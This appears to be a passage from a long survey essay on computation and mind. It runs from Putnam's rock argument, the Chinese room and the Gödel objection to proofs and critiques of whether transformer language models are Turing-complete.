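With the first set of labels the rock alternates between A and B, and with the other it cycles through A, B and C. The same method works for any machine without inputs, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements all of them. For machines with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that an object with the right outputs implements every machine that would produce them. In 1990 John Searle, another American philosopher, claimed that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern that matches any computer program (Rescorla 2015, *The Computational Theory of Mind*).

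If Putnam and Searle are right, the brain computes only in the sense that a wall does. The difference between a finite-state machine and a more powerful one would also mean nothing for physical objects.

### What the rock lacks

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched the rock to a single run of a machine, not to the machine itself. The rule "A goes to B" has to hold reliably, so that the rock would have gone from A to B even if a cloud had covered the sun. A machine's table also has rules that a given run never uses, and the object would have to follow those too if they applied. A pocket calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 is adding partly because it would have shown 6 for 2 + 4.

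He then found a way around his own objection. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Scratches on the surface could serve as a dial. Take a machine whose states A and B alternate, as do C and D. With the dial in position 1, we label the clock's states A, B, A, B, and in position 2 we label them C, D, C, D. With these labels, every rule of the machine holds reliably, and the same method works for any other machine without inputs.

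Chalmers's final answer was to require an object to have a separate physical part for each part of the computation's state, since a real computer's state consists of the states of many parts. Twenty on-off switches, for example, have 1,048,576 combinations. To implement a machine made of them, an object needs twenty parts that would move from any of those combinations to the correct next one. A chip is built to do this, but there is no reason to expect it of twenty parts of a rock. Every object still implements some trivial machine, such as one with a single state, but Chalmers regards that as harmless.

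Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, applied the point about unused rules to consciousness. Over a limited time, every ordinary object, such as a rock, passes through the same series of states as a given program running on a given input. If running the program on that input would produce a conscious experience, then either the rock has the experience too, or the computer's experience depends on what it would have done with inputs it never received, which Bishop finds implausible. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for consciousness, but not for the everyday notion of computing, because people who buy a calculator care what it would do with other sums.

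In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) defines computing as executing an algorithm. A device executes an algorithm if a formal description of the algorithm, and of the machinery that runs it, models the device in the right way. Putnam's labels fail because he chose them after the computation was known. To label a rock's state "21" as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, we must first work out the answer ourselves. The labels on a calculator's keys and display stay fixed, so we can use it to find an answer we don't already know.

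The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini adds that computing must be the object's function, as pumping blood is the heart's. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is an organized set of parts whose function is to process something according to rules that do not depend on what that thing is made of. A stomach has functions but does not compute, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food, whereas addition can be done with beads or voltages. The account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty chip makes a calculator show 5 for 2 + 2, the calculator has failed to add on Piccinini's account, whereas Chalmers's account implies that it is correctly implementing some other computation.

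Nobody designed the brain, so applying the mechanistic account to it requires a theory of what its parts are for. Rescorla also reports the objection that psychologists identify many of the brain's computations by what they represent, such as the distance to an object, while the mechanistic account usually leaves representation out.

In 2024 Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed a test that does not mention functions. Each physical state that stands for a computational state must reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as that computational state does. The rock fails because knowing that it is in s₅ reveals that four steps have passed, while knowing only that the machine is in state A does not. In a laptop, the exact voltage within the range that stands for 1 is meant to reveal nothing more about the computation than the 1 itself does.

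All these accounts exclude the rock and include the laptop. Whether the brain meets their conditions is a matter for neuroscience.

### The argument from simulation

People often argue, without relying on neuroscience, that a computer can do whatever a mind does. They reason that a universal machine can carry out any procedure we can describe in steps, and that what the brain does can presumably be described that way.

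Searle endorsed part of this in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that, by Church's thesis, a digital computer can simulate anything we can characterize precisely enough as a set of steps, and that it follows trivially that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Samuel Guttenplan similarly claimed in his *Companion to the Philosophy of Mind* (1994) that some Turing machine can mimic the relations between the brain's inputs and outputs, as long as mathematics can describe those relations.

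Copeland objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the 1936 arguments support neither claim, because they concern clerks working by rote, not neurons.

Taken literally, both claims also have counterexamples. The busy beaver function S(n) has an exact mathematical definition, yet no Turing machine computes it. "At step n, write 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not" precisely describes a set of steps, but no Turing machine can carry them all out. Searle could answer that he meant steps simple enough for a clerk to do by rote. That narrower principle is correct, but he would still need to show that the brain's activity breaks down into such steps.

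The argument can be repaired with the bold version of the physical thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system to any required accuracy. Brains are physical systems and nobody has observed an uncomputable process in nature, so the conclusion is reasonable. But it now depends on physics and doesn't follow trivially from anything proved in 1936. It also leaves open whether the simulation would finish soon enough to be useful.

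### Simulating a mind and having one

Searle believed that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would have a mind. He compared it to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. By following the rules, the person responds to written Chinese questions with answers that seem to come from a native speaker. Like Turing's clerk, the person applies the rules without understanding the conversation. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding.

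A frequent reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book and the slips, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book, do all the work mentally, and still not understand Chinese. His critics do not think this settles the question, because someone can follow a program by rote without understanding what it does.

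The rainstorm comparison works only if simulating a mind, like simulating a storm, fails to produce the real thing. Simulating some things does produce them. When Turing's universal machine simulates another machine's calculation, the digits it prints are just as correct, and a simulated game of chess has a real winner. Chalmers thinks minds are like this because he holds that mental states depend on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. On his view, a computer with the same pattern would have the same mental states. People who think that a mind needs living tissue reject this. Both sides can accept the Church-Turing thesis, because it is about calculating the values of functions.

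Defenders of the computational theory of mind need other evidence for it. In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini mainly cite how well it explains mental phenomena, its contribution to the mind-body problem, and the success of computational modelling and artificial intelligence. They think it still has to be reconciled with consciousness and with how the brain works.

### Turing's case for digital computers

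In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing allowed only digital computers in the game, and argued that this is less of a restriction than it seems.

A digital computer is meant to do anything a human computer could do by following a book of rules, with its store in place of the human's paper. Turing considered discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. One of his examples was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one position. The wheel has three positions and the lever has two settings, so a table of six lines gives the wheel's next position in every case. A digital computer with this table can work out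 what the wheel will do next, so with enough speed and storage it can imitate the wheel, or any other discrete-state machine, without the interrogator noticing.

The nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a slight difference in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to the result. Turing accepted this but thought the interrogator in the imitation game could not take advantage of it. His example was the differential analyser, an analogue machine that might give any answer close to 3.14 when asked for the value of π. A digital computer cannot predict the exact answer, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find it hard to tell the two machines apart.

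This argument does not require simulating every neuron, because the computer only has to give the kind of answers a person might give. Turing believed that some digital computer would succeed, but did not present this as a consequence of his 1936 paper. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, he pointed out that a computer can imitate a brain only if the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. He added that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied that such prediction is possible, because of the uncertainty in quantum mechanics.

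### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose a machine M prints exactly those statements about whole numbers that a certain mathematician can prove. Gödel's method produces a statement G that is true if and only if M never prints G. If M did print G, it could confirm that it had done so, and would then print the opposite of G as well. So if M never contradicts itself, it never prints G, and G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, so she can prove something that M cannot. M could be any machine, so no machine matches her.

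The weak point is the condition that M never contradicts itself. She has proved only "if M is consistent, then G", and M can print that too. To prove G itself, she has to know that M is consistent. But M encodes everything she is able to prove, and its rule table might be far too complicated for anyone to tell whether it is consistent. Mathematicians have misjudged consistency before. Gottlob Frege published a system meant as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

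Penrose later argued that mathematicians do know that their own methods are sound. Chalmers replied that this assumption is the problem, because any sufficiently capable reasoner that is certain of its own soundness falls into contradiction, whether or not it is a machine. Rescorla reports a wide consensus that the argument from Gödel's theorem fails, though human abilities might still exceed those of Turing machines for some other reason. Gödel, who thought the mind keeps developing in use, drew a more careful conclusion in 1951. He held that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve, but his theorem does not determine which.

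Turing had answered a version of the argument in 1950, calling it "the mathematical objection". He accepted that every machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, such as certain questions about the behaviour of machines closely related to itself. But he said that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that doing better than one machine does not mean doing better than all of them, since another machine might do better still.

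Turing had also argued in his 1947 lecture that a machine that has to be infallible cannot be intelligent. Gödel's theorem restricts machines that never assert a falsehood, but it does not prevent a machine from guessing, making mistakes and correcting them, as mathematicians do. Humans have shown no sign of being free from such limits either. For example, nobody has proved whether the Turing machine Antihydra halts.

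### Navigation as computation

If minds compute, a further question is what kind of machinery they use. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought needs a system of symbols structured like sentences. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they held that networks of simple units cannot explain this unless they implement such a system. Piccinini (2026), in *Allocentric Navigation is Computationally Universal*, challenges the related claim that the brain's navigation machinery is too weak to support thought. An allocentric map records where things are in relation to one another, not to the animal.

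He proves in three ways that an idealized navigator with such a map is Turing-complete. One proof uses a known result that a machine with only two counters can simulate any Turing machine if the input is suitably coded. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter, or tests whether the counter is at 0 and subtracts 1 if it is not. Two movable markers represent the counters, one on an east-west line and the other on a north-south line. If a counter is at 5, its marker is five places from the origin. To add 1, the navigator travels to the marker and pushes it one place further out, so higher counts require longer trips.

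Another proof treats a path of landmarks as a tape. Each landmark holds one symbol, which the navigator can replace, and walking along the path corresponds to moving along the tape. The last proof uses a two-dimensional field of landmarks with no ready-made path, where each landmark indicates only the directions of the next and previous ones. The navigation can take place in the world or in the animal's imagination.

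Piccinini admits that the results are mathematically unsurprising, because his constructions closely resemble older theoretical machines whose memory is a network of linked locations instead of a tape. The results depend on an unlimited map, perfect memory and exact movement, which no animal has. He does not claim that brains work as Turing machines. The proofs answer the objection that map-like machinery is too weak in principle to support symbolic thought. But they are not evidence that the brain uses its maps in this way, because many other designs could also be proved Turing-complete.

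### A neural network made of goats

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, used the same abundance of universal systems to criticize research on language models. He built and trained a small neural network inside the strategy game *Age of Empires II*. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, a goat on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. Scripts in the game's scenario editor make the goats act as logic gates, and the goats wait their turn on ice ramps, which keeps the steps of the calculation in order.

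*If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (de Wynter, 2026) examines attributes, such as morality or an understanding of language, that many researchers ascribe to language models. De Wynter proves that the game is Turing-complete, so goats in the game could, given enough room and time, run the same program as a language model and give the same answers. Anyone who infers understanding from the answers alone must also ascribe it to the goats and to any other sufficiently powerful system, such as one made of LEGO. De Wynter calls the attributes "empirically non-unique" and recommends that researchers begin by assuming that nothing about a language model is unique in this respect, and state exactly what they are measuring.

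The goats are a better example than Putnam's rock. Changing the input makes them produce a different and correct output, so they pass the tests that the rock fails. De Wynter neither argues nor shows that language models lack understanding. Someone who shares Chalmers's view can hold that a herd running the right program, however slowly, would understand whatever the language model understands.

The argument also applies more directly to language models than to people. A language model is already a program, so goats could run it in principle. Whether they could do the same for a human brain depends on the bold version of the physical thesis.

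## The case that language models are Turing-complete

A language model is a program, so a Turing machine with enough time and tape can run it. It is harder to say whether a language model can compute anything a Turing machine can. Since 2019, researchers have published proofs that it can, under various assumptions about how much text the model can take in and how precise its arithmetic is.

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. In the first, called attention, every position in the text collects information from itself and the positions before it. The network compares a "query" computed at the receiving position with a "key" computed at each of those positions, and gives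 more weight to closer matches. In the second, a small feed-forward network transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the numbers at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary. The software chooses a token with a high score, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

The network has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Many models therefore write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that they read back before they answer. In the proofs, this text serves as the Turing machine's tape.

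### Generated text as a tape

A transformer can only add tokens at the end of its text, so it cannot go back and change a symbol as a Turing machine does. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, explain how to get around this. Each generated token stands for one step of the Turing machine and records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. The text is a record of changes to the tape, from which the transformer can work out everything it needs for the next step:

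- The last token gives the machine's current state.
- The starting square plus all the moves so far gives the square the head is on.
- The latest token that wrote on that square gives the symbol there. If no token has written on it, the symbol is the one in the original input.

Take a machine that swaps two binary digits. It picks up the first digit and leaves an x in its place, puts that digit on the second square while picking up the one there, and then goes back to the x and replaces it with the second digit. Its states "carry 0" and "carry 1" record which digit it is holding. On the input 01 it takes four steps:

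| Step | Head's square | Symbol there | Token generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, from the input | enter "carry 0", write x, go right |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1, from the input | enter "carry 1", write 0, go left |
| 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | x, from token 1 | enter "end", write 1, go right |
| 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 | 0, from token 2 | halt |

The tape now holds 10. At step 3, the input still has a 0 in the first position, but token 1 later wrote an x there, so the x counts.

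Attention can do both lookups. If it gives every token the same weight, it produces the average of the moves, and multiplying by the number of tokens gives their sum. At step 4 the average of +1, −1 and +1 is 1/3, so the sum is 1 and the head is one square to the right of where it started.

To find the symbol on the head's square, h, the network gives each earlier token the score 2ha − a², where a is the square that token wrote on. This score equals h² − (h − a)², so it is highest when a = h. At step 4, the head is on square 2. Tokens 1 and 3 wrote on square 1 and score 3, while token 2 wrote on square 2 and scores 4. If several tokens wrote on the head's square, a small bonus for later tokens selects the latest one. The bonus is at most a half, and tokens for other squares score at least 1 lower, so it cannot make them win. The feed-forward network then applies the machine's finite rule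 table to the state and the symbol.

Turing's universal machine writes out a full snapshot after every move. This transformer writes a single token and reconstructs the rest.

### The first proof, and what longer chains add

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave the first proof that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. They announced it at a conference in 2019 and published it in 2021 as *Attention is Turing Complete*. The context window, the text the model can take in at one step, has to hold the input and the whole record of the computation. The proof also assumes "hard" attention, which puts all its weight on the best match, and exact arithmetic with fractions of any length. Siegelmann and Sontag's earlier proof for recurrent networks with rational weights also relied on exact arithmetic.

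A network needs precise numbers to tell positions in a text apart. A billion positions require about 30 binary digits, and each doubling of the text adds one more. The required precision grows slowly but without limit, and Pérez and colleagues showed that their kind of transformer is not Turing-complete if its precision is fixed.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved Turing-completeness for transformers with a single stack of layers, like those behind today's chatbots. Their transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens. They also proved that a Turing machine can compute t tokens for an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, because each new token depends only on the text before it. A chain of thought therefore gives at most a roughly quadratic speedup over a Turing machine.

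These two results show how much a chain of a given length adds:

| Length of the chain | If n is 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 tokens | At most what circuits of a fixed depth can do |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | At most what a Turing machine can do with about log n squares of working tape |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Simulate any finite-state machine, among other things |
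| Polynomial in n, such as n² | about 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

If some widely believed conjectures are true, a transformer that answers without first generating intermediate tokens cannot simulate every finite-state machine, or always tell whether a route connects two points in a network. For an input of length n, about n² intermediate tokens are enough to solve the route problem. Merrill and Sabharwal found no particular problem that becomes solvable when the number of intermediate tokens grows only logarithmically with n.

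The constructions behind the last two rows need small changes to the standard design, such as attention that leaves out the token at the current position. The limits hold with or without these changes.

### The program in the prompt

In these proofs the rule table is built into the transformer's weights, the numbers that training would normally set, so each Turing machine needs its own transformer. In practice, people use one language model for many tasks and describe each task in a prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024) that there is a single finite transformer that can be prompted to compute any computable function, with one prompt per function that works for inputs of any length. The prompt serves the same purpose as the standard description on the tape of Turing's universal machine.

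Qiu and colleagues did not put Turing machines into the prompt directly, because a machine can have any number of states and tapes while a transformer has a fixed vocabulary. They designed a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose program is a numbered list of simple instructions. Each instruction moves a head one square, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction if the current square holds a certain digit, or halts. This program moves the head on tape A to the next 0 on its right:

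0. Move one square right on A.
1. If the square on A holds 1, go to instruction 0.
2. Halt.

The transformer records each instruction in its chain of thought as it carries it out. Simulating t steps of an ordinary Turing machine takes about t log t tokens, so using one model for every computation adds only a logarithmic factor.

The transformer's weights are finite, so it cannot have memorised infinitely many functions, and the finite prompt cannot contain the answers for infinitely many possible inputs. Qiu and colleagues point out that the existence of such a transformer also follows from applying the earlier proof of Pérez and colleagues to a universal machine. Their own contribution was a simple explicit construction with low computational overhead, though they still assume hard attention, exact arithmetic and a precision that grows logarithmically with the length of the computation.

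### Fixed precision

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the need for growing precision by avoiding counting. Their transformer simulates a machine that keeps its symbols in a queue, removing one from the front and adding one at the back at each step. The queue can hold the contents of a Turing machine's tape as a loop, and repeated steps bring each square to the front in turn.

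A sliding context window behaves like a queue, since each new token pushes out the oldest one. At each step, attention only needs to find the oldest token in the window, which holds the symbol at the front of the queue, and the newest, which holds the machine's state. The network doesn't have to calculate the position of the tape head, and one layer with one attention head is enough for the simulation.

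The window has to be only about as long as the number of squares the Turing machine uses, not as long as the whole computation. Li and Wang proved that transformers of fixed size with a window proportional to s can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve with a tape proportional to s, provided s is at least the length of the input. This makes the window much shorter for problems that take a long time but little memory, such as searching for the solution to a puzzle.

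This construction needs a longer chain, because the machine may have to cycle through the whole queue to move the head one square to the left. A computation with a million steps on 1,000 squares needs a window of about 1,000 tokens but a chain of up to about a billion, whereas the construction of Pérez and colleagues needs a window and a chain of about a million tokens each.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, December 2025) reduced the number of tokens per step by replacing the single queue with several of increasing length. The shortest queues hold the symbols near the head, and the long queues are needed only occasionally. Simulating one step of a Turing machine that uses s squares of tape takes about sᶜ tokens, and adding attention heads or layers can make c as small as one likes. For a million squares and c = 1/6, this is about 10 tokens per step instead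 of a million, leaving out constant factors.

Li and Wang's result is consistent with the finding that fixed precision is not enough. Their constructions keep the same weights and precision for longer inputs, but the positional encoding, which indicates how far apart two tokens are, has to change with the length of the window. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that most such proofs supply a family of transformers, one for each limit on input length, rather than a single fixed model.

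### Ordinary attention

All these constructions use hard attention, while real models use softmax, which gives every token a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The tokens other than the right one therefore always get some weight. If the right token scores 10 points more than each of the others, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of each. In a text of a million tokens, the others together still have about 45 times as much weight as the right one. With a lead of 20 points, they would have about 0.2 percent as much. The lead therefore has to grow with the length of the text, but in several earlier constructions it shrinks.

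Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, gave the first proof for softmax. They simulated a machine with counters instead of a tape, like the one in Piccinini's proof about navigation, so they did not need to find the head's square. Each token records how the counters change, and a counter is above zero if the increases in the text so far exceed the decreases. Softmax attention compares such totals well. When the order of the input's letters matters, the network also needs information about the distance between tokens. Without it, the construction cannot even recognise palindromes. The proof also multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the length of the text, which ordinary models do not do.

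Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) note in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that coding a whole tape as a number makes the token count grow exponentially with the number of steps simulated. Their own construction needs only about one token per step and tolerates the rounding that real models use. The numbers that pass between its layers are all −1, 0 or 1, so extra layers can correct any error smaller than a quarter by moving each number back to the nearest of the three. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

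In exchange, the network must be larger for longer computations. Its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles both. In one version, the transformer regularly writes a summary of the tape, the state and the head's position, much like one of Turing's snapshots, and continues from that summary alone. The context window then only needs to be about as long as the part of the tape in use.

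The table compares the constructions for a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s squares, leaving out constant factors and assuming the input is no longer than t.

| Construction | Attention | Precision | Context window | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | log t | t | t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | log t | t | t |
| Qiu and colleagues | hard | log t | t log t | t log t |
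| Li and Wang, June 2025 | hard | fixed | s | t × s |
| Li and Wang, December 2025 | hard | fixed | s | t × sᶜ |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | t | exponential in t | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | softmax | log log s | s | t |

A transformer can also do part of the computation without writing it down. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, adapted the construction with several queues to a network that runs the same layers L times before it produces each token. Each token then covers L steps of the computation, which shortens both the window and the chain by a factor of L. A version with softmax works at fixed precision if the arithmetic follows certain rules. The proof assumes that the network's internal memory already holds the right values when the computation starts. Zhou and Lu conjecture that in real models,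 the length of a visible chain of thought need not measure how much computation produced an answer.

### What a transformer can express and what it can learn

Proponents conclude that the transformer design does not limit what a language model can compute. According to *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026), a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle simulate any algorithm, which helps to justify training models to reason at length before they answer. On this view, the proofs that transformers cannot solve certain problems apply to models that answer immediately, and the remaining limits are time and memory, as for any computer.

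Li and colleagues also answered the objection that a transformer imitating a Turing machine would be far too slow. Sorting a million items takes an ordinary program about 20 million steps, but a Turing machine may need some 20 trillion because it has to move along its tape. Li's team showed how some transformers can carry out a program's instructions directly, with the number of tokens per instruction growing only with the square of the logarithm of the program's input length and running time.

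All these results are about expressiveness, meaning what a transformer could do with the best possible weights. They leave open the question of learnability, which is whether training would find such weights. Researchers set the weights in these constructions by hand. In Li and Wang's construction of June 2025, the three matrices that control attention have only six non-zero entries between them, and the tokens stand for a machine's symbols and states, not words. A real language model gets its weights from training on large amounts of text, and none of the proofs shows that such training produces a network that simulates arbitrary machines.

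Pérez and colleagues had already warned that Turing-completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Jiang and colleagues later proved a result about learning, but for an idealised procedure that searches for a simple transformer giving the right chain of thought for every input up to some length. If that length is great enough, the transformer it finds also works for all longer inputs. The theorem does not cover ordinary training, which adjusts the weights a little at a time on a sample of examples.

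To test whether their theory predicts what small transformers learn, Brösamle and Eckstein trained some to imitate a standard Sudoku-solving program, which tries digits and goes back when it gets stuck. A six-layer network learned to do this when it wrote regular summaries. Without summaries, networks of the same size did badly on chains as long as 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved the problem, as the theory suggested, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference.

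A larger network with 12 layers, trained with summaries on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. Training can therefore find weights that carry out one algorithm reliably over millions of steps. But this network learned from complete records of that algorithm running, and it needed the same amount of memory for every puzzle.

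## The case that a fixed language model is not

Unlike the Sudoku-solving network, a Turing machine may need ever more memory. A published language model, however, has the same weights, number format and maximum context window for every task. Critics argue that most of the proofs are not about such a model.

### An essay and its correction

Akhlaghpour (2024), in *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, reviewed sixteen papers and concluded that none had shown the standard transformer to be Turing-complete. By his count, five papers wrongly claim Turing-completeness for their models, and eight describe Turing-complete models that differ from transformers in some essential way. He thinks the oldest, *Universal Transformers* (2018) by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, does both. Its informal proof switches attention off, uses an operation on neighbouring positions instead, and runs for as many rounds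 as the input has tokens. Such a network always stops after that many rounds, but a Turing machine may need far more steps.

In the first version of the essay, from April 2023, Akhlaghpour argued that a finite-state machine can simulate any transformer, because a context window has a maximum length and so can hold only finitely many texts. He later withdrew this argument as false, because attention compares a position with however many positions come before it, and the weights don't limit that number. A model may do badly on texts longer than those in its training, but he treats that as a separate question. He also accepts arithmetic whose precision grows with the task, as long as it stays finite, and compares this to switching to a computer with more memory.

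### One model or a family of models

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, credit the essay as their inspiration but object to what Akhlaghpour came to accept. In their view, a transformer with a longer window or more precise numbers is a different transformer.

The argument is that to prove transformers are Turing-complete, one has to show that for every Turing machine, a single transformer gives the same results on inputs of every length. If the window or the precision has to grow with the input, the proof shows only that for every Turing machine and every length, there is a transformer that works up to that length.

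The weaker claim is easy to satisfy. A table with 100 entries gives the product of any two one-digit numbers, one with 10,000 entries covers numbers of up to two digits, and there is a large enough table for every length, but nobody would call multiplication tables Turing-complete. If the members of a family need not have anything in common, the family can even do what no Turing machine can, because its nth member could have the answer to the nth case of the halting problem built in.

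Cui and colleagues compare the transformer proofs to a 1972 result by John Savage about circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps for inputs of a given length, a circuit with a number of gates proportional to t² also solves it for that length. The result is useful, but each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so no single circuit is universal. They regard the transformer proofs in the same way, as sound results about how much window and precision a computation needs. In their survey, all the proofs let the window grow, and only two, including Li and Wang's, keep the precision fixed.

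The comparison with circuits fits some of the proofs poorly. In the construction of Pérez and colleagues, the same weights work for every length, and only the text and the number of digits grow. The comparison fits Brösamle and Eckstein's construction better, because their network needs more layers for longer computations.

### A model and the software around it

Cui and colleagues describe a language model in use as a fixed system with these parts:

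- *A transformer*, with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of N tokens. It turns the contents of the window into scores for the next token.
- *A decoding rule*, which picks a token from the scores, for instance by always taking the highest.
- *A context manager*, the software that stores the text. At each step it decides which tokens go into the window, and it updates the stored text when a new token comes out.

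The transformer and the decoding rule together act as a finite lookup table that gives one next token for each possible content of the window. Whether the system can do more than a finite-state machine therefore depends on the context manager. The table below combines the results of Cui and colleagues with those of the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans and his co-authors.

| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
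|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | At most what a finite-state machine can |
| Removes one token from the front of the stored text and adds one at the end | What a Turing machine can with a tape proportional to the input |
| The same, but sometimes adds two tokens | Whatever any Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Whatever any Turing machine can |

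### What a summary loses

When a conversation has nearly filled the window, many products ask the model for a short summary, delete the old text and continue from the summary. Cui and colleagues cite the commands for this in Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code. They prove that if a system manages its context only in this way, a Turing machine can simulate it while reading the input once from left to right and using a fixed amount of working tape. A Turing machine with those limits can do no more than a finite-state machine.

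Suppose a system has to read two strings of eleven binary digits, one after the other, and report whether they are the same. The first string fills its window, so the system replaces that string with a summary of ten binary digits. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible strings but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible summaries, so at least two different strings, u and v, have the same summary.

Now let the second string be u. The right answer is "same" if the first string was u and "different" if it was v. But once the summary has replaced the first string, the system holds the same text in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

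Better summaries of the same length would not help, and longer ones would help only up to a point. Summaries of eleven digits fail for strings of twelve, and any fixed length is too short for some strings, so no system of this kind can compare strings of every length. For similar reasons, none can recognise every palindrome or check every addition.

With realistic numbers the limit is higher but still within reach. A summary of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. There are more binary strings of 16,610 digits, or about two kilobytes, than possible summaries.

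Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries can record a Turing machine's whole tape only because the window in their construction grows with the tape.

### A queue longer than the window

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, studied a context manager that keeps the text in a queue, as Li and Wang's does, but the queue can be much longer than the window. The model receives only the symbols at the front of the queue and produces the symbol to add at the end.

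A model can do useful work even with a window of two symbols. Suppose the queue holds a, b, c and d, with a star on c, and the star has to move one place to the left. The model needs only one rule, which is to repeat the first symbol it receives, with a star if the second symbol has one and without one otherwise.

| Queue | Symbols in the window | Symbol produced |
|---|---|---|
| a b c★ d | a b | a |
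| b c★ d a | b c★ | b★ |
| c★ d a b★ | c★ d | c |
| d a b★ c | | |

If we read the queue as a loop, the order of the symbols is unchanged and the star is now on b. The star can mark the position of a Turing machine's head. Moving it to the right takes many more steps, because each new symbol depends only on the old one and the symbol after it, so the signal has to travel the long way round the loop. With a queue of 100 symbols, it takes 200 steps to move the head one square to the left and about 980,000 to move it one square to the right.

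Each step removes one symbol and adds one, so the queue stays the same length as the input. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with this context manager can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute with a tape whose length is proportional to the input's, and that a window of two tokens is enough. Unlike a summarising system, this system can compare strings of any length.

The system is not Turing-complete, however. Like a computer with a fixed memory, it must halt or repeat a state, in this case within Kⁿ steps for a queue of length n with K different symbols. A Turing machine could therefore always determine whether the system halts, which would be impossible if the system could simulate every Turing machine.

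Removing this limit requires a queue that can grow. Schuurmans and colleagues let the model produce two symbols instead of one when the simulated head moves past the end of the tape and needs a new square. With this change, the system can simulate any Turing machine.

To test this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, they translated a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules for a queue, only 16 of which produce two symbols. They wrote a prompt listing the rules and checked that the model, with all randomness switched off, applied each one correctly. Every call to the model contains only this prompt and two symbols, so the check covered every possible case. The weights, the context window and the precision stay fixed, and only the queue grows.

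The result meets the requirement for a single fixed model, but the model only has to look up one of 2,027 entries in a table in the prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that a 4-gram model, which predicts each symbol from just the previous three, could simulate any Turing machine in the same way.

### An external memory

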